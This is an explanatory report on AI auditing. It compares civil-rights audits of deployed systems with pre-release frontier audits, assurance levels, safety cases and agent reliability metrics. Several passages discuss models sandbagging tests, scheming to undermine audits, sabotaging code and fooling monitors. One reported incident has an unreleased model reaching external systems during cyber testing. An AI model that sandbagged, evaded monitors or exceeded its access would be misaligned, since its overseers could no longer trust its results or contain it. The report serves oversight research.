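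Results by group also have a legal use. A common measure in employment is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a hiring tool passes 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio is 28/40, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so an applicant's lawyer can use a low ratio as initial evidence. New York City's law on hiring software makes employers publish these ratios. Gender Shades gives a reason to calculate them for combinations of groups. Face++ misclassified the gender of 0.7% of darker-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women, and a single error rate for everyone with darker skin would have hidden that difference.

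Publication matters because the people affected usually can't commission an audit. If only the company sees the results, it can repair the product or do nothing, and the applicants it has already turned away never learn that they may have a claim. Naming companies also lets buyers compare them. The Gender Shades team told the companies their results before publishing, much as security researchers do with software flaws.

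A right to test would protect outsiders whom the company hasn't invited. Bogen did this sort of work earlier in her career at Upturn, a policy group, where she co-wrote research showing how Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased outcomes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The researchers bought ads like any other customer and looked at who saw them. In 2022 the company, by then called Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to build a system to reduce such disparities. That settlement is close to what researchers of present harms mean by a remedy.

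Outsiders risk being banned or sued for this work. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying they had broken its privacy rules. A "safe harbour" would stop companies from suing or banning people who test a system in good faith. In its 2025 comments on a draft report by a Californian working group on advanced AI, the Center for Democracy and Technology supported safe harbours and policies for reporting flaws responsibly.

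One reason to include affected people in an audit is that they know where to look for problems. An engineer may not think to test a benefits system on someone who changes address every few weeks, but a claimant who has lost payments that way will. Bogen warns that auditors without access to this experience can miss the problems they set out to find. She also wants the budget to include pay for participants, which is sensible because the people with the least money would otherwise be working for free.

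### Four kinds of scope

Supporters of these design choices sometimes understate how much the choices conflict. An audit that measures one ratio can trigger a penalty but will detect only the harm it was built to measure, while an open-ended inquiry may reveal something new and still fail to persuade a judge. Bogen orders audits and other assessments by scope, from broadest to narrowest.

| Scope | Example | What it is good for | Main weakness |
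|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Interviews with communities the system may affect | Finding harms nobody expected | Critics call it unrigorous, and a company running one can avoid awkward subjects |
| Structured | A human rights impact assessment | Checking a system against a full list of known harms | It can miss a harm that is not on the list |
| Focused | A study of whether a system helps people make sexual images of others without consent | Understanding one harm thoroughly | It leaves the others aside |
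| Specific | A hiring tool's adverse impact ratio | Triggering repairs, penalties or a ban | A number chosen too early can hide important problems |

The success of Gender Shades, an audit by independent researchers, has probably encouraged people to think of audits mostly as measurements. Bogen wants auditors to say which version of a system they tested and to decide before the test what result would worry them. Otherwise a company can see a ratio of 0.7 and only then decide that 0.7 is acceptable.

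Audits by a company's own staff are useful because employees can see the training data and internal records, and because their work produces documents that a regulator can later demand. But Bogen thinks only highly independent auditors, free to choose their questions and describe their findings as they like, can put enough outside pressure on a company to make it take a neglected harm seriously.

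Even an independent audit with a clear result may not lead a platform to change. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any conclusion other than "positive" must come with suggested improvements and a timetable. Bogen points out that the law sets no concrete expectations for how platforms should deal with particular risks, so getting them to make the right changes will probably remain difficult.

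### The worry about industry's audits

In 2026, outside assessment gained support among the companies it would examine. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill from members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would place outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories. It also reports that Anthropic and Microsoft have floated similar ideas.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, where Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab, has been wary of this enthusiasm. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), published in September, warns that a poorly built assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. Broadband Breakfast reports that a September paper Bogen co-wrote for the organisation warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant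 to restrain it, and of "regulatory moats", rules so expensive to follow that they keep smaller competitors out. The paper also notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties.

Recent legislation gives that last point some support. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains. Under a draft federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, auditors would also judge whether the developer's measures were adequate against catastrophic risks. Under either bill,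 an auditor could do the job well without checking whether hiring software built on the model rejects more women than men.

The federal draft could also have left researchers of present harms with less than they already had, because it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though not laws on their deployment. Transformer wrote that it might block some child safety bills without providing an adequate federal replacement.

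A right to sue for discrimination is of little use to someone who can't obtain the evidence, and an audit would provide it. This weakens the argument, made by people focused on catastrophic risks, that a new audit law should start where there is no law at all. They can fairly point out that civil rights law already covers hiring, housing and credit, while until recently no law covered a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

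The meaning of "third-party" is also disputed. In its comments to California, the Center for Democracy and Technology reserved the term for people who have no contract with the developer, and called an auditor under contract a second party. By that definition, and regardless of the term the law uses, an auditor whom the developer commissions under the Illinois law would be a second party.

Bogen argued in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. For someone who wants a remedy, the useful part of an audit law may well be the clause that sets out what the company must repair after the audit, and by when.

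### Whether this prepares anyone for a catastrophe

Some researchers of present harms believe that institutions built to address those harms are also the best preparation for catastrophic risks. A government that has learned to audit hiring software will have inspectors, powers to demand documents, a channel for complaints and some experience of fining large companies. It could use all of these against a worse danger later. They argue that a government that can't get reliable information about a hiring tool is unlikely to get it about a model that deceives its developer.

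This argument is partly convincing. Bogen's rules about setting a threshold in advance and naming the version tested apply just as well to tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. So does the Center for Democracy & Technology's request that developers publish enough scientific detail about their tests for independent experts to criticise and repeat them. Officials who have enforced such rules against a reluctant company will also be better at enforcing them the next time.

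But nobody seems to have shown that the preparation works, and Gender Shades suggests why it might not. That audit was possible because the programs were on sale, anyone could send them a photograph, and the researchers could check each answer. With 1,270 photographs, they could count errors and compare groups. An auditor looking for a catastrophic ability may have no product to buy and no agreed right answer, and cannot wait for enough real cases to compare.

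The more serious problem is that an audit of each use begins when somebody uses the system, but some dangers arise before then. A thief could steal a model from the developer's computers before its release, or the model could act outside its limits while the developer's staff were using it. After release, the same model may be used in thousands of products. An auditor could examine a tutoring program, a translation service and a hiring tool, find nothing wrong, and still not learn that the underlying model can give useful help with a pathogen. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that credible audits of the leading developers depend on deep, secure access to non-public information, which is much more than Buolamwini and Gebru had or needed.

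The Center for Democracy & Technology accepts much of this. In comments to California, it criticised the draft report for leaving out third-party assessments before release, and asked the working group to consider how to encourage developers to allow them. It argued that publishing these assessments warns people before effects that may be irreversible appear on a large scale. It also pointed out that after release, developers now make frequent small updates to their models, none important enough for a new safety document, which together can change the risks considerably. It suggested requiring developers to report at regular intervals as well as at each major release.

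So the reply works against audits that look only at deployed products, but not against everyone who studies present harms. It still weakens the claim that their institutions are the *best* preparation, because an agency that had audited only products on sale would need new legal powers and staff with different training before it could examine a model still in the laboratory.

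## What researchers of catastrophic risk want from audits and disclosure

Researchers of catastrophic risk worry most about models that haven't been released yet. Audits after release come too late, because the developer may already be using the model to write code on its own computers, and managers racing a competitor could cut safety tests short. These researchers therefore want outsiders to check a developer's claims about its models, security and decisions early enough to act on the findings.

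An incident in 2026 supports the worry. OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems in August after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The most detailed plan for such checks is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. They want third parties to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge the developers' systems and practices against laws, standards and industry best practice. Its 48 authors don't all endorse every part of it. Some work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that already test models for developers and would gain work if the plan succeeded.

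### Why publication is not enough

Brundage and colleagues treat public disclosure as a baseline for audits to build on. They don't think disclosure is enough on its own, partly because developers have good reasons to keep some facts secret. If a company published exactly how it tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the details might help someone make one. A full account of its safeguards would help people break them. Companies' published results also often leave out the test conditions, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

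They also expect public information to become less useful. Developers may keep dangerous models for internal use, or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards. When several models work on a problem together, the final answer reveals little about how they reached it. A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which testers call sandbagging.

Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of what can happen when companies check themselves. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management. This is a good argument for independence, but aircraft inspectors also had detailed technical standards to apply, and existing AI regulations contain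 few.

That gap limits what an audit can achieve, since a company can easily meet its own claims if they are vague. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply outside standards too, and support disclosure laws that make developers commit to claims specific enough to be worth checking.

Some evidence suggests that having outsiders examine models before release is worthwhile. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested unreleased models and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

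Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws were no longer enough, though his company had backed them in California, New York and Illinois. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he pointed to the effect of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model on cybersecurity. He called for mandatory third-party testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency with the power to block a model.

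### Which harms the audits would cover

Brundage and colleagues cover a wider range of risks than Amodei's list does. They sort these risks into four categories, and their examples include many present harms.

| Category | Examples on a very large scale | Examples of present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Fraud; sexual images of people who did not consent |
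| Unintended behaviour | Loss of control over a system | False medical information; faulty code; deleted files |
| Information security | Theft or sabotage of a highly capable model | Leaks of users' data |
| Emergent social phenomena | None given | Addiction to AI; emotional dependence; encouragement of self-harm |

According to the paper's comparison, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act includes the last category, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes only part of it. This audit would help a parent whose child has become dependent on a chatbot more than either state law would.

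The plan would do much less for a job applicant. None of the examples in the four categories is discrimination. The paper's glossary lists "biased outputs" under unintended behaviour, but only where the behaviour is serious enough to risk large-scale harm. Fairness otherwise comes up in a line on cryptography, as a property developers might one day be able to prove. The plan also leaves out companies that only use or build on other people's models, so a firm that turned a general-purpose model into hiring software would not be audited.

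Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against the 300 most recent reports in the AI Incident Database and found that the categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve a frontier system or didn't cause very significant harm. These exceptions matter for present harms because a conventional hiring program isn't a frontier system, and somebody has to decide whether a rejected applicant has suffered "very significant" harm.

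They answer that this audit is one layer among several. They focus on developers because fixing the underlying model benefits every product built on it, and they argue that an audit of such a product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. This division of labour is sensible, but it helps the applicant only if legislators also enact the other layers.

### Auditing the whole company

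An audit can be accurate about the system it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a developer's public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. A reader who applies this finding to the whole company could be wrong, because the developer may also have given one customer a version with weaker safeguards, and its researchers may be using a more capable model that nobody outside the company knows about.

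A chatbot can suddenly become more dangerous without any change to its underlying model, for example if the company gives the model access to a new tool or loosens a filter. A model that refuses a dangerous request may also carry out the same task when software splits it into many innocent-looking steps. Strong safeguards on the public product do little good if the company stores the model carelessly, because a thief can run a stolen copy without them. At least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

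For these reasons, the auditors would examine all of a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. The hardware matters because a large training run uses many chips, so unexplained chip use may point to a model the company hasn't mentioned. On governance, auditors would ask who can stop a release and whether the people who write safety documents have reasons to make those documents look good. Researchers of present harms ask a similar question when they study how a hospital uses a program in practice, though about the customer's organisation instead of the developer's.

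Audit conclusions would also lapse when the conditions behind them changed. Each certificate would name those conditions, such as the model version, the safeguard settings and how customers access the model. A material change to any of them would suspend the certificate until an auditor had reviewed it. Auditors might examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, return after a major training run or a serious incident, and leave the product's daily behaviour to automated monitoring. This would address the Center for Democracy & Technology's complaint about small updates that together change the risks. But nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material, and a developer that updates its products every week would have an interest in a high threshold.

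### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, each with wider access and fewer assumptions than the one below. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system through its interface, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents and key staff | Most of what the company says, including that its documents match its practice | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
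| 2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; records of computing use; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving anyone | The company followed its own release procedure for this model |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, and any process, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
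| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections by separate teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed restrictions even if it tried hard to evade them |

Level 1 can expose dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or an obvious gap between a company's policy and its documents. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions wouldn't call Level 1 an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples.

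At level 2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. She reruns some of the company's tests and checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. This lets her catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but someone determined to deceive her could still succeed. The paper equates this level with the "reasonable assurance" of a financial audit, so AI developers at levels 3 and 4 would face stricter scrutiny than public companies do when their accounts are audited.

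Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for any developer whose systems are within a year of the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer says that nobody inside the company uses a new model without monitoring. The claim matters because an unmonitored model could tamper with the company's other systems before anyone noticed. Before testing the claim, the auditor has to find out what it means. "The model" could be one version or every variant, and "monitoring" could mean that a computer stores a log or a person reads the alarms.

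At level 1, the auditor reads the monitoring policy, interviews the manager responsible and gets a signed statement that the policy applies to all internal use. If the company agrees, she might also send the model a few suspicious requests to see whether they raise an alarm. If she finds no problems, she can report that a policy exists, that the monitor worked where she tried it, and that she saw nothing to contradict the statement. She has to take the company's word that its staff have no other way to reach the model.

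At level 2, she can look for other ways. Suppose the company's records list 60,000 internal jobs that used the model in the past three months. She picks 300 at random and looks for the monitoring log of each. If the monitor missed any of them, the claim is false as stated. If all 300 were monitored, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the listed jobs went unmonitored, because at a rate of 1% or more, a sample of 300 would include no unmonitored jobs less than one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.049). Almost 600 jobs could still have gone unmonitored. She may learn more from interviews, for example if an engineer mentions that his team switches the monitor off when it slows down an experiment.

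Her arithmetic is reliable only if the list of jobs is complete. If someone has copied the model to machines that don't appear in the records, she could keep sampling and never find out. Brundage and colleagues concede that level 2 can't detect such "shadow" systems.

### Why the top two levels are out of reach

To reach level 3, the auditor would need to know that the list is complete. Brundage and colleagues consider this the central difficulty, because small acts can have very large consequences. For example, an employee can switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick.

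They suggest some remedies that need no new technology, such as paying bounties to whistleblowers who reveal a hidden system. Others would need new technology, such as thorough "compute accounting", in which a company would record what its chips were doing precisely enough to leave no large block of computing time unexplained. Another is "proof of training", which would use cryptography to tie a finished model to its recorded training run.

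The access that auditors need is also a risk, because anyone who can inspect a model in full might leak it. A company could vet the auditors and divide the secrets among them, or use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about private data without revealing anything else. These proofs still need too much computation to be practical at this scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that hides the auditor's questions from the company and the model from the auditor, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

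Verification has to continue after an audit ends. One idea is a "data diode", a device that lets information out of a data centre but not in. It could send a constant signal to show that the machines were still running the audited model.

Brundage and colleagues thought that if large investments began soon, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, though they marked both dates as uncertain. They also wrote in January 2026 that models would not be able to undermine an audit by sophisticated scheming for at least a few months, a minimum that has now passed. An auditor at the higher levels would eventually have to rule out deception by the model as well as by the company.

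### Compliance reviews and safety cases

A cheaper option is to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. METR first proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three companies' frameworks that all state an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how an independent reviewer could assess a company's compliance. It gives minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for practical questions such as what the reviewer may read and what the public is told. The paper lists better compliance and more confidence inside and outside the company as expected benefits, and the cost, the risk of leaks and possible damage to the company's reputation as drawbacks.

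Reputational damage is a strange drawback from the public's point of view, because a company that has broken its promises ought to lose some of its reputation. But it helps explain why companies might prefer a review whose results stay private.

The larger weakness is that companies write their own frameworks. Brundage and colleagues observe that these documents often set a very high bar for unacceptable risk and describe the effect of safeguards vaguely. They can also leave things out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its process for assessing severe risks to externally deployed models, but to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight. A reviewer who checked only compliance with such a document might never examine the claim about internal monitoring. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 have the same weakness.

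Safety cases put more of the burden on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used them, but the debate about how to adapt them to frontier AI has just begun.

A company that wants to let its engineers use a new model might argue in its safety case that the model could try to sabotage their code, that a monitor would catch it, and that tests with planted sabotage show how often the monitor succeeds. An auditor can then challenge a specific step, such as whether the planted examples were too easy to spot or whether the engineers can use the model in a way that bypasses the monitor. A test score alone is much less useful to the auditor because it lacks the reasoning that connects it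 to safety. At level 2, auditors would verify most or all parts of such a case.

The usual definition of a safety case concerns deployment, but for people who fear loss of control, that may be too late. eWeek reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. A safety case for training would state in advance what the developer has to show before a run may begin.

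### Embedded evaluators and agreements to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that each AI developer give a team of third-party evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. This was the first step in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that developers should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

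American regulators already place people inside nuclear power plants and the most important banks, and Brundage and colleagues had listed embedded auditors among the routes to their higher levels. An embedded evaluator could notice the same day that a team had switched off its monitor. But employees don't see everything that goes on in a large company, so an evaluator with similar access could still miss things. The evaluators' independence would depend on their contracts.

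The next part of the plan is of little use to researchers of present harms. A developer may refuse to slow down alone, even if it thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, because it would lose ground to its competitors. It might agree if it could be sure the others were slowing down too. Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better "with the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators". He concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need the government's support.

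Some people who fear a catastrophe do not think that verified good practice would be enough. In November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the standard Anthropic wants others to copy is "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the danger would remain even if evaluators confirmed that every company was keeping its promises.

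Agreements between states would need the strictest checks. Brundage and colleagues doubt that rival governments would let each other's officials inspect their AI companies closely, and suggest independent auditors as intermediaries. They designed level 4 with such cases in mind, including cooperation between the United States and China, and borrowed from arms control the assumption that the other side will cheat if it can. They know of no third party that has yet tested a Chinese model before release. China's rules on storing data within the country and American export controls would make it hard for foreign auditors to work in either country.

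Better verification can't make parties willing to agree. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all supported the slowdown. So the first real test of verification for this purpose is likely to be an agreement among American companies. Such an agreement would need less than level 4, but it would still depend on each company trusting the evaluators' reports on the others.

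## The case for putting reliability first

Some researchers want regulators to ask whether an AI system works before they ask whether it is fair or whether people can control it. They think this should interest both people who work on present harms and people who work on catastrophic risks. A benefits program that miscalculates payments already hurts people, and a monitor that misses a dangerous model's behaviour could later let the model hurt far more.

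### Products that do not work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made this case in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* on behalf of people already harmed by faulty systems. Michigan's MiDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with a face recognition programme after a trial with a reported error rate of 100%.

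They argue that critics of AI often assume, like the industry, that products work as advertised. Auditors of hiring tools usually check the adverse impact ratio but rarely check whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job. If it doesn't, improving the ratio only makes an arbitrary selection fairer. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

Raji and colleagues sorted 283 cases from a database of AI controversies by the cause of failure. Some developers attempted the impossible, such as telling from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others did the engineering badly. Idaho, for example, calculated disability assistance from records so poor that it had to throw away two-thirds of them. Some systems failed in use, like the Google search model that answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do. In other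 cases, the seller misled the buyer. Amazon said that police should set its face recognition to a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, but it marketed the product with thresholds of 80% or 85%.

The cases are all failures, so they can't show what share of AI products fail. But the law already has ways to deal with many of these failures. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive, and a buyer can sue under a warranty. An employer whose tool rejects women more often than men has to show that the tool predicts job performance, which makes discrimination claims easier. Product liability was a gap, since as of 2022 defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States. The European Union has since extended its product liability rules to software, for products sold from December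 2026.

Raji and colleagues were much less interested in loss of control. They called the fear "extremely premature" because it depends on the assumption that AI works. That argument was more convincing in 2022 than it is now. The unreleased OpenAI model that reached outside systems during cyber tests in 2026 worked well enough to cause trouble. A system can also be unreliable and still dangerous, such as an agent that breaks into one in three of the computers it targets.

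Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, connected reliability to catastrophic risk in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, partly because organisations won't give a system important work until it has done well at less important work. They argue that an AI that followed instructions so literally that it would endanger people to make more paperclips would have failed long before anyone gave it the power to do so. In slides for a talk, Narayanan calls the difference between what a model can do and what it does reliably the "capability-reliability gap". Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work, which is different from answering exam questions.

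### What an average score leaves out

Suppose two airlines each use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a booking database, and each agent handles 60% of requests correctly. The first agent always succeeds at the same 60% of requests and always fails at the others, so the airline can send those to a person. The second has a 60% chance of success on every request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by giving each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds. The first agent scores 1 on every task, because p is always 1 or 0. The second scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. It has a 99% chance of getting a request right at least once in five tries, but only an 8% chance of getting it right all five times.

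Consistency is one of four dimensions they drew from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. They split the four into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What the tester does | Example of a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeats a task and compares the outcomes, actions and costs | The agent approves a refund in three runs and refuses it in two |
| Robustness | Rewords the request, changes the data format or makes a tool fail | The agent understands "Friday morning" but books the wrong flight for "Friday AM" |
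| Predictability | Compares the agent's confidence with its results | The agent is right only 55% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure |
| Safety | Counts broken rules and grades the harm | The agent deletes shared documents, where a safer one would misname a folder |

"Safety" here means only that failures do limited damage. To calculate it, Rabanser and colleagues score each rule breach 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. They multiply the average score by the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, and subtract the result from 1. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

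But their safety score is also an average. An agent that commits a serious breach in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a trivial breach in 4%. No single failure can count for more than four trivial ones, even if it destroys a company's records. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The worst breach therefore matters more than this score for catastrophic risk. Rabanser and colleagues partly allow for this by making it a hard constraint that the safety measures must not fall.

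The researchers tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, had 165 tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. The second, τ-bench, simulated an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of each, changed the data formats, and in separate runs made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

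Over those two years or so, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, although the models became much more accurate. Newer models matched their confidence to their success rate better and broke fewer rules, but they still often failed at tasks they had completed in another run. Most models handled tool failures well, but a simple rewording of the request could still worsen some models' performance. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to do the same task. The most common rule violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

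Two sets of tasks are a narrow base for conclusions about agents in general, and an airline can't work out from 26 requests how often the agent would fail with its own customers. A language model judged the breaches, which adds errors of its own. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could, so agents in real use may be less consistent than these results suggest. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the study is good evidence that a higher accuracy score doesn't guarantee a matching rise in reliability.

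### Long tasks

Small error rates add up when an agent works through many steps. If a task has 20 independent steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task about 82% of the time (0.99^20). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, which means cutting its errors from one step in 100 to about one in 2,000.

Errors at different steps are seldom independent. An agent that misunderstands the request at the start may get all 20 steps wrong. If its errors always occurred together, an error rate of 1% per step would mean that 99% of tasks succeeded. Fewer tasks would fail than if the errors were independent, but the failures would be harder to catch, since comparing one step with another would show no disagreement.

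METR's measurements show how much the verdict on a model depends on the success rate someone requires. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It also estimates the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In late 2025 it published these figures for two leading models:

| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
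|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Newer models have overtaken both models, and the estimates were rough, so the small difference at 80% could be chance. But Opus 4.5's clear lead at a 50% success rate disappeared at 80%, where its horizon was less than a tenth as long.

If a model made errors at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 divided by ln 0.5 is 0.32. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half, more than three times what METR found. So the model was probably also failing at some tasks that people finish quickly. Even at a constant error rate, someone who needed 99% success could have trusted it only with tasks of up to about four minutes.

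A hospital would look at the 99% horizon. A researcher who studies misuse may find even the 50% horizon too strict a test, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. The two communities can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same results show a model that is ready for use or already dangerous.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a company claims that its program makes a dangerous dosing error less than once in 10,000 uses. If testers run it n times and see no such error, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. The same reasoning applied to the auditor who found monitoring logs for all 300 jobs in her sample. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an error rate p of about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To support its claim, the company needs about 30,000 trials with no dangerous errors. If one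 occurs, it needs about 47,000 trials in total.

This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the testers wrote 300 patient cases and ran each 100 times. If all runs of the same case had the same outcome, the 30,000 trials would provide no more information than 300, and the testers could only rule out error rates above 1%. Weaker correlation also greatly reduces the effective number of trials. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 trials are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 900.

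Correlated failures matter after release as well, because thousands of customers may use copies of the same model. Suppose a million copies each do one job a day and fail at a rate of 1 in 10,000. If they fail independently, about 100 fail every day, and the developer soon finds out. If they all fail together, most days have no failures, but about once every 27 years a million happen at once. A test lasting several months would almost certainly miss this.

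Aviation regulators have dealt with rare disasters for longer than AI regulators have. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show through flights alone that an aircraft meets this target, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years in the air. Engineers instead analyse the design to find out which parts could fail, what backs up each one, and whether a single cause could disable both a part and its backup.

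A developer could use similar reasoning for a model that might sabotage its work. Suppose 30,000 clean trials suggest that the model attempts sabotage in fewer than 1 in 10,000 jobs, and a monitor catches all of 3,000 planted attempts, suggesting that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the model's attempts and the monitor's misses are independent, sabotage gets through in fewer than 1 in 10 million jobs, though with slightly lower confidence. Testing the model and monitor together to show this directly would take 30 million clean trials. But the two failures may well be linked, since a model capable of attempting subtle sabotage may also be capable of fooling the monitor. The developer therefore has to argue that the failures are independent, for example because the model can't see or alter the monitor. It also has to limit what the model can reach if both fail.

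Testing can show that a system reliably avoids frequent harms, such as wrong refunds or misidentified faces, but not that it reliably avoids very rare disasters. For those, a test score can support one step of an argument about design and containment, as in the safety cases that catastrophic-risk researchers want auditors to examine.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

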